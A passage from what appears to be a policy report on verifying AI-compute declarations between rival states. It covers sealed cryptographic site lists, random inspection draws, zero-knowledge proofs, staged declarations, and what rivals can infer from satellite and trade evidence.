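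An inspectorate that held the list could answer "declared" or "not declared" in the same way, but its copy could be stolen. With a sealed list, only the host has a readable copy, and nobody has to trust the inspectorate to report its contents honestly. The questions still reveal secrets on both sides, because each confirmed site gives A an address and each challenge shows B what A's satellites or spies have noticed.

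### Who chooses the next site

Philippe and colleagues propose their method for a freeze, in which North Korea would stop making weapons material and agree not to move weapons between sites. It would open a few entries at a time, inspectors would visit those sites, and the United States would offer concessions in return. They acknowledge that North Korea might want to choose the order and start with sites that were already known or less sensitive.

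That choice matters a great deal. Suppose four of State B's 40 entries are false and ten sites are to be opened:

| Who chooses the ten sites | Chance of reaching a false entry |
|---|---|
| B chooses all ten | 0% |
| B chooses five and a random draw picks five | 48% |
| A random draw picks all ten | 70% |

If B always chose which entries to open, it could open all 36 honest ones first, and at ten sites a year inspectors would not reach a false one for more than three years. The mixed arrangement might be a reasonable compromise early on, before B had seen whether A would keep its promises.

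A random draw needs a numbered list as well as the grid, because a randomly chosen point on the map would almost always be empty. Patton and Podvig work out such a draw in detail in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In their approach, which they call demonstrative verification, a state voluntarily makes a promise and then publicly shows that it is keeping it, without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

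In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to put missiles in no more than 100. It publishes the location of every silo, then seals a numbered list of 200 empty ones and publishes a hash for each line. Every six months, a line is chosen at random, and the state must show that the silo on that line is empty, for instance by leaving its cover open for commercial satellites to photograph. The random number could come from a public source to prevent tampering, such as the University of Chile's random-number service, which draws on earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport. The state finds out which silo it must show just one day ahead, too late to remove a missile.

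The demonstrations support a ceiling of 100 missiles without revealing the actual number, which might be only 30. If the state actually had 150, at least 50 of the 200 lines would be false (assuming no silo appeared twice). Each draw would have a 25% chance of picking a false line, and four draws over two years would have a 68% chance of picking at least one. The state could try to empty the extra silos before each draw and refill them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig think that so many loading operations would be hard to hide.

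A state with only 150 empty silos could also list 50 of them twice, so that every line was true. To guard against this, each draw opens two lines, and the state demonstrates one of the two silos. Patton and Podvig admit that this check is unlikely to find duplicates. With 50 repeated silos, it would catch a pair about once in 400 draws. Comparing all the lines opened over ten years would raise the chance to about 80%, but only if the state kept the same list, and Patton and Podvig let the state replace its list at any time. The map grid avoids the problem because each location has only one leaf.

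### Proving a total without opening the sites

Missiles in silos are easy to count because each silo holds at most one. Data centres vary so much in size that proving some of them empty would reveal little about a country's total compute. State B would instead have to show that the hidden figures on its list add up to the total it declared.

A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, might do this. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "warhead passport", developed by Perry and Daniil Zhukov, that uses such proofs. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends the other side a sealed record and a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, which might require, for example, that a rail journey take between 72 and 80 hours. Each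 record also contains the hash of the previous one, so the owner cannot rewrite a warhead's history. The other side can later ask to see selected details, such as the location.

In tests on a rented server, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 25 milliseconds to check. The proofs cover individual changes and do not give the total number of warheads. The records also hide the total, because outsiders cannot tell which records belong to the same warhead until the owner reveals the links.

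*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) is an earlier proposal that does aim to confirm numerical limits. It relies on opening selected entries and comparing them with what inspectors find, rather than on proving a sum.

Still, the mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs should allow a proof of a total. State B would have to prove three things about its sealed list:

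- the 64 entries produce the published root;
- no entry has a negative chip count;
- the counts add up to 2.5 million.

Without the rule on negative counts, B could list 3 million real H100-equivalents and an imaginary site with minus 500,000, for a total of 2.5 million. Building a 64-leaf tree takes only 127 hashes, so the proof should be practical. The same proof for a grid with millions of leaves would take far more computing, and B would also need to prove that the numbered list and the grid contained the same sites.

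B could also prove a less exact claim, such as that the total is between 1 and 10 million, or that it is no more than 10 million. If the treaty froze both sides' compute, each side could prove that its new sealed list added up to no more than its last one, without revealing either total.

A sealed site list would make a capacity band much more useful. On its own, a band of 1 to 10 million chips leaves State B room for 75 secret clusters of 100,000 chips each. If B also committed to a sealed list, any unlisted cluster or false chip count would be a violation, even though State A wouldn't know B's total or most of its site addresses.

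The proof would cover only what B had written down. If B understated every site by 10%, the false figures would still add up. Perry notes that any such system depends on accurate underlying data. The United States and Russia already run databases of their warheads and have strong reasons to keep them accurate, since a mistake could mean a lost weapon. The US government has no comparable database of AI chips, because it doesn't require companies to report their clusters. A sealed list of American data centres could therefore be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive.

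Opening sites at random would also gradually reveal the total. Suppose that five of B's sites hold 200,000 H100-equivalents each and the other 35 hold about 43,000 each. If A saw the contents of ten randomly chosen sites and knew that there were 40, it could estimate the total by multiplying the average by 40. The estimate would typically be off by about 600,000, so A would know the total far more precisely than it would from a band of 1 to 10 million. B could hide the number of sites by adding blank entries to the list, but A would gradually learn from the draws how many entries were blank. To keep its total vague, B would have to let inspectors check each site's figures without passing them on to A.

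### What a sealed list can't do

The escrow does little about Kim's worry that the Americans would not believe him. A commitment proves only that the host hasn't changed the list, which could have been false from the start. The United States could call a sealed list untrustworthy on the day it received the code, and North Korea could answer only by opening entries. Each successful inspection would make the remaining entries more credible, but in the meantime the United States would have to negotiate over a document it couldn't read.

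The host can also stop opening entries. Suppose State B opens 12 sites, then refuses to open a thirteenth picked by random draw, claiming it is too sensitive. State A can see that B has broken the agreement, but it can't read the entry from the published root. Leaving a readable copy with a neutral country would solve this problem, but it would also give spies another file to steal.

If the talks collapse, B cannot make the 12 opened sites secret again. A's concessions may be much easier to undo, since a government can reimpose sanctions in a day. B therefore has good reason to begin with sites that A already knows about, though A learns the least from those. Under the escrow, B gives up secrecy gradually and can stop before the loss becomes serious, which is probably the most that a country in North Korea's position could expect.

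Compute is harder to seal than a frozen arsenal because it changes quickly. With new lists every 90 days, B could correct a false entry before anyone opened it. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new commitment include the hash of the previous one, which would bind the host to its whole history. An inspector could then ask to open an old entry, but visiting the site wouldn't show how many chips it had held a year earlier. The inspector would need old camera footage or delivery records.

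An old sealed list could still help with supply accounting. Glaser and Philippe suggest that states could commit to their inventories long before any treaty, so they could later prove where particular weapons had been. If Washington and Beijing sealed lists of their large clusters now, a treaty signed in 2030 could start from records that neither government could have adjusted to suit the negotiations.

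#### Which hash function to trust

Each government may suspect that the other's preferred hash function has a hidden flaw. The warhead passport uses an American function and a Russian one together and joins the results. The United States and China could do the same with SHA-256 and SM3, the Chinese standard. Anyone trying to swap an entry would then have to defeat both functions, but a flaw in either might still expose secrets. Philippe and colleagues therefore point to more elaborate combinations that protect against both swapped entries and exposed secrets.

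Hash functions also become less secure as attacks improve. Cryptographers expected SHA-1, an older standard, to fail, and years later researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash. A treaty would need to let states reseal their lists with newer functions.

#### Whether any state has used it

No state appears to have filed an arms-control declaration as a cryptographic escrow. The idea dates back to at least 1990, when, according to Perry, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar for NATO and Soviet conventional forces. Researchers showed a prototype of the warhead passport to the State Department in 2023. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment that would ideally use one of 50 empty American silos, but do not report carrying it out.

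The North Korean case that inspired the escrow never reached an exchange of lists. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Appears to Reject Trump’s Offer for Talks* describes a more recent attempt to restart negotiations. For AI, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing to all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand to check parts of it.

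### Declaring the largest clusters first

A simpler way to open a list in stages is by size. Scher and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to a single deadline in their draft treaty. States would declare every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and every one above 10,000 within the next 30 days, with smaller ones to follow. The draft's two-year timetable, described earlier, starts faster, with every data centre above 10,000 due on day 1.

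This order suits inspectors because the clusters that are easiest to find also hold most of the chips and could carry out a banned training run soonest. It would also give intelligence agencies time to improve their search for smaller sites.

For a state that fears attack, this order is much less attractive because it reveals the most valuable targets first. In the first ten days, State B would reveal the five sites that hold 1 million of its 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It would reveal the other 35 in the next stage, so State A would have the full list by day 40. An escrow could keep some of those addresses secret for years, but secrecy is less useful for the largest sites, which State A's satellites have probably found already.

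Scher and colleagues warn that staging could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Suppose B declares its five largest sites on day 10, then spends the next month taking about 2,900 H100-equivalents from each of the other 35. Each of those sites would lose only about 7% of its chips, and B would have enough for a hidden cluster of 100,000. B could then declare the remaining chips on day 40, and an inspector who counted them would find every figure correct.

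B would find this much harder if it had to seal the full list on day 1 and open it in order of size. The sealed entries would commit B to a chip count for each of the 40 sites before any inspection began, so if B removed chips on day 20, inspectors would find a shortage when they arrived. B could still leave chips off the list, but it would have to decide which ones before it knew where inspectors would go first. The draft's appendix offers another safeguard, in which inspectors and local officials would go to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

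However, a government can seal a complete list on day 1 only if it already knows which clusters are in its country. The two-year timetable exists largely because governments would need time to find small clusters through sales records, interviews and inspections. A workable compromise might be to seal the entries for all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1 and add smaller ones by fixed dates. For each late entry, owners would have to show when they bought the chips and where they had kept them since, so that B could not take chips from a large site and later declare them as a newly discovered small one.

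## What a rival can work out from coarse figures and outside evidence

State B can seal its site list and round its total, but it can't stop State A from photographing its data centres, reading chip makers' accounts or comparing customs records. A coarse declaration hides only what A can't estimate from such evidence. Published estimates of American and Chinese compute give a rough minimum for what the two governments know about each other, because intelligence agencies can read everything outside researchers read and also have their own satellites and informants.

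### Estimates of the national stocks

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, the research group that tracks large sites by satellite. Its *AI Chip Sales* uses revenue, prices, company statements and press reports to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. Most of its 90% intervals (ranges that should contain the true figure nine times out of ten) extend a factor of about 1.5 either way from the central estimate. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because Nvidia discloses the most.

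Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the same chips among their buyers. It counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, not the laboratory that uses it, and doesn't list its country. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

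The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways. One method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legal supply chains and allows for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of traders selling banned chips in China by the volume each one handles. They gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined estimate of 660,000 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Legal imports and domestic factories had supplied roughly another 1.2 million. China's total at the end of 2025 was probably between 1.5 and 2.8 million, but the true range is wider because the 1.2 million is also an estimate.

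*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the publicly reported large machines. Customs and production data, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, show where chips have ended up since 2022.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Chips by destination, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
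| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 to 1 |

The ratios differ mainly because the counts cover different things. The list of known supercomputers is a small sample, since Epoch AI's cluster data cover only about 10–20% of global performance, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned website that uses them. The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate, about 3% of the world's compute, to China's 5% reduces the 14 to 1 ratio to about 9 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also uses a ratio of 9 to 1.

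If China had declared a band of 1 to 10 million for the end of 2025, American analysts would have learned nothing from it. The band would not have hidden much either, since outsiders could already place China's stock within a factor of about two, between 1.5 and 2.8 million. A declared band of 2 to 4 million would have narrowed that range to between 2 and 2.8 million, and a band of 1 to 2 million would have narrowed it to between 1.5 and 2 million. A lagging power has more reason to fear declaring an exact total, because analysts could subtract their estimate of its legally acquired stock to work out how much was smuggled, and the only error would be the error in the legal estimate.

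### Measuring one site from above

To estimate what a single data centre holds, Epoch AI first looks for news reports, permits and company statements that place it, and then buys satellite images. Modern AI buildings give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls. Analysts count the units and their fans and work out how much heat they can remove. From this they calculate the power available to the computers, and from the power they estimate the number of chips:

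chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other equipment)

They usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened.

The power estimates are good, and Epoch AI expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. But estimates based on cooling equipment can also be badly wrong. Analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside to base an estimate on.

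The best-studied Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found four buildings with dense cooling. They judged that three were running, partly because coloured smears in the satellite images showed that fan blades were turning. They estimated that the campus held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. The chip estimate is much less certain than the power estimate because the analysts also had to estimate which chips Huawei had installed and how full the racks were.

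#### Thinner coverage of China

Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database of sites covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American. The database began with 13, all in the United States, and Globaia's *The Build-out* counts three Chinese sites among 86. If nearly all the capacity in the database is American, the database covers roughly 60% of American compute.

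The share is far smaller for China. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of that size would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of China's stock at the end of 2025 and a smaller share today. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

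Part of the difference is that American companies leave more on the public record. They have to apply for air-quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications may include blueprints, addresses and the owner's name. Chinese analysts can read these documents as easily as anyone else. Far fewer such documents are available for Chinese sites, so researchers have to rely more on satellite images.

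If both countries exchanged equally detailed site lists, China would therefore reveal more. Beijing could already find most of the large American sites in public sources, whereas a Chinese list would give Washington dozens of sites that no public database includes. American intelligence agencies may well know of many of them, in which case the difference in what each side would learn is smaller than public sources suggest. But even if Washington has much better secret information about China than Beijing has about the United States, Beijing can't be sure of that and will probably negotiate as if the sites missing from public databases were still secret.

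Exact totals could reveal more about the United States than about China in absolute terms. A 20% error in an estimate of about 14 million American H100-equivalents is 2.8 million, equal to the top of the range for China's whole stock. American officials might care about this if they were planning a surge they wanted to keep quiet. They would have less reason to care about the ratio between the two countries' stocks, which American researchers already publish.

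### What a declaration adds

In principle, a state loses nothing by disclosing a fact that its rival's own monitoring would have revealed anyway. To apply this to a compute declaration, the state has to compare what the rival would know with and without it, and the answer differs for each field.

Declaring a large site's location gives a rival less new information than any other field, since satellites can usually find the site anyway. At Horinger, for example, the builders demolished villages to make room for the campus. Locations of sites under about 100 megawatts are more revealing because these sites are harder to find, and Epoch AI admits that it misses many of them.

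Declaring a site's size gives away more than declaring its location. A satellite can show that Horinger has three working buildings, but outside estimates of its size span a fourfold range, which an honest entry on a site list would replace with a single number. That number would be of little use to a missile planner, who would target the same buildings either way, but more useful to an economist estimating how many chips Huawei's suppliers can make.

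The type of chip is even harder to see. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled its campus with its own chips, which is reasonable for Huawei but would be risky for an internet company that might have bought smuggled ones. Nvidia's B200 performs at about 2.5 H100-equivalents and the Ascend 910C at about 0.76, so a B200 has more than three times the capacity of a 910C. Declaring the chip type would correct the rival's estimate of computing capacity and expose any smuggling.

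Outsiders know least about how compute is used, so declaring use gives a rival the most new information. Even with a perfect analysis of a building, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who is using it or how much of it they use, because rental contracts are often secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without rules that make sellers identify their customers. Harack and colleagues say that a state can learn on its own the broad pattern of a rival's investment in compute and power, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing.

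Declaring the location of a site that a rival has already found still helps the rival slightly. Without a declaration, its analysts have to decide whether the building is a data centre, keep watching it and allow for being wrong. A declaration settles the question and frees them to look for something else. They also learn which of their guesses were right, which makes their next guess better.

### Working out a site from two totals

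A state that declares only a national total can still reveal the size of one site if its rival compares two declarations. Suppose State B's total rises from 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in half a year, and satellites show one new campus opening in that time. If analysts in its rival, State A, think that B's other sites account for between zero and 50,000 of the increase after retirements, they can infer that the campus holds between 250,000 and 300,000.

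With satellite images alone and an error like the one at Horinger, a central estimate of 270,000 chips would have had a range from 120,000 to 470,000. The declaration reduces the width of the range for this site from 350,000 chips to 50,000, even though it gives no address or site figures.

Rounding only partly hides how fast B's stock is growing. If both totals are correct to the nearest 100,000, each can be off by up to 50,000, so the true increase lies between 200,000 and 400,000. Rounding to the nearest 500,000 would make the totals 2.5 and 3 million, and the increase could then be anything up to 1 million. But these errors don't accumulate over time, because growth over any period is the last total minus the first. Growth over five years therefore has the same maximum error as growth over six months. If the rounding rule stays the same as B's stock grows, it hides a smaller share of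 the total.

Delay doesn't help much here either, because State A can keep its old images. If B's figures for June arrive the following June, A can compare them with images from the month they cover.

The comparison works only if the new site is large beside everything else that changed. Huawei's campus shows when it would fail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives dates for each step in its growth:

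| Date | Building that had opened | Total at the campus (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 |

If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and its stock was growing by half each year, it was adding more than 200,000 a quarter. The 40,000 that arrived with Building 5 would not have stood out in a national total, but they would have been much easier to spot in a subtotal for Inner Mongolia, where fewer sites would have changed that quarter. A rival can therefore learn a good deal about individual sites from regional subtotals, even though they list no addresses.

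An exact total can also improve a rival's estimates of sites that have not changed at all. Suppose State A has found all 40 of B's sites and its satellite estimates for them add up to 3 million. B declares 2.5 million. If A believes the declaration, it can conclude that its method runs too high, perhaps because it assumed that B's racks were fuller than they are, and cut every estimate by a sixth. A site that A had put at 75,000 would drop to 62,500. This works for errors that all the sites share. (It also depends on A believing B, since the same discrepancy could mean that B is hiding 500,000 chips.)

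Analysts have already made this kind of comparison with routine trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI found the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### When one company makes up most of a total

A total can reveal the approximate capacity of a company that accounts for most of it. Suppose that three operators in one of State A's regions have 900,000, 80,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents, and A publishes the regional subtotal of 1 million. The second operator can subtract its own 80,000 and conclude that the largest has no more than 920,000, about 2% above the true figure. If there were only two operators, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

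Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish, say, the output of a county with one big factory. Many withhold any figure with fewer than three contributors. They may also use a test called the *p*-percent rule, which allows publication only if

total − largest − second largest ≥ *p*% of the largest

The left side is the amount the second-largest contributor can't account for when it estimates the largest contributor's figure. In the example it is 20,000. If *p* is 10, the right side is 90,000, so the office would withhold the subtotal.

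If A publishes its national total of 9 million and the subtotals for all but one of its regions, anyone can work out the missing subtotal by subtraction. The office therefore has to withhold at least one more subtotal or merge two regions. A treaty could copy both rules for regional subtotals, but it couldn't withhold a national total that is subject to a cap.

An American national total would pass the test. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google, the largest, has about 25%. Even if the second company had as much as Google, the other three would have 21% between them, far more than a tenth of Google's share. A subtotal for Tennessee would probably fail because SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, is there. It has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

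These rules protect a company from its competitors, who normally know only their own figures. A rival government may know several companies' figures from annual reports and satellite images, and can subtract them all from the declared total. If State B had good estimates for four of State A's five largest operators, A's total would give it a fair estimate of the fifth. Negotiators who borrow a statistical rule should therefore assume that the rival knows much more than the competitors the rule was designed for.

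### Reports that show a laboratory's timetable

A series of reports about how chips are used can reveal more than a series of totals. Daley warns that repeated aggregate reports may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the reports with data on power consumption, hiring and publications to work out when a new model is due. It could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better tools, so a state has to consider what they might reveal in future.

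Suppose a laboratory with 200,000 H100-equivalents reports one number a week, the share of its chips that are training models. The share is 40% for months, rises to 85% for ten weeks and then falls back. A rival would infer that the laboratory had just finished a large training run and would probably release a model soon. It could also estimate the size of the run, since an extra 90,000 chips for ten weeks comes to about 150 million chip-hours, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations at the efficiency assumed in the draft treaty.

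If the laboratory reported a yearly average instead, the figure would be 49%, which could have many possible explanations. But an inspectorate that received only yearly averages couldn't catch a banned run in time. How often the reports arrive matters much more here than how many decimal places they include.

Daley wants designers to build systems that report compliance separately from all other information and let the inspected side check what the other side collected and kept. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. Daley says this doesn't show that a whole inspection system would be safe against a hostile state, which could combine the system's output with intelligence from other sources.

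### How well compute indicates capability

Even a rival that knew the exact compute total would not know how good the other side's AI was. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States had far more compute. They came close but did not catch up. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead in November 2026 at six to nine months and said the United States had roughly seven times as much compute. Chan, in testimony to a House committee, said the best Chinese models lagged by several months or more.

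The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has compared figures. At that rate, a country's stock takes about two years to grow sevenfold and about 2.3 years to grow ninefold. So China is more than two years behind in compute but less than one year behind in models. If State A's analysts had only the two totals, they would probably overestimate their lead in what the models can do.

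A national total includes a great deal of compute that has little to do with the best models. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. The large American companies also use their chips to choose advertisements and rank search results, and rent chips to ordinary businesses. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, much less than the national ratio of 9 to 1.

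The way each country divides its compute could therefore matter more than the total. If State A used 15% of its 9 million H100-equivalents (1.35 million) for research and training, and State B used half of its 2.5 million (1.25 million), the two would have almost the same amount for that work. Anyone who saw only the totals would see a ratio of 3.6 to 1 and could not tell that B had nearly caught up in research. Parrack considers a similar objection, that China might pool its compute when the United States could not.

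More compute doesn't speed up research proportionally either, because some work has to happen in sequence. Parrack suggests that an advantage of 3.5 to 1 may make research only about 1.9 times as fast. On that estimate, State A's research would be almost twice as fast as its rival's if both countries used the same share of their compute for research.

The link between chips and capability is weaker still because a country's models can improve without any change in its declared stock of chips. A more efficient training method lets a laboratory get the same model from fewer chips, and the laboratory can sometimes copy such a method from a rival's published work. It may also steal a finished model or train its own on a rival's output, which Parrack thinks could wipe out much of the American lead overnight. Daley notes that models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by reasoning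 for longer when people use them.

The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. Chinese chips tend to be less useful than expected from their specifications because their software is bug-prone and poorly documented. An H100-equivalent of Ascend chips may therefore be less useful than one of Nvidia chips. The unit also doesn't count improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Raw capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A country that bought newer chips could gain a good deal of useful capacity that its declaration would not show.

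A country's total compute is a better guide to how much AI it can run than to how advanced its models are. Parrack points out that if two countries have models of about equal quality, the one with nine times the compute could run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its offices, laboratories and armed forces. The total is therefore close to what a government needs to know if it is worried about an economic or military contest between similar systems. It is weak evidence of whether a rival will reach superintelligence first. The lag between the two countries' released models is better evidence of that, and anyone can measure it without a treaty, although it leaves out whatever the laboratories have kept private.

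If two forecasts by Epoch AI are right, China would reveal more about its capabilities by declaring an exact total in 2028 than it would today. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would tie their progress more closely to total supply. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Export controls could therefore widen the gap in hardware.
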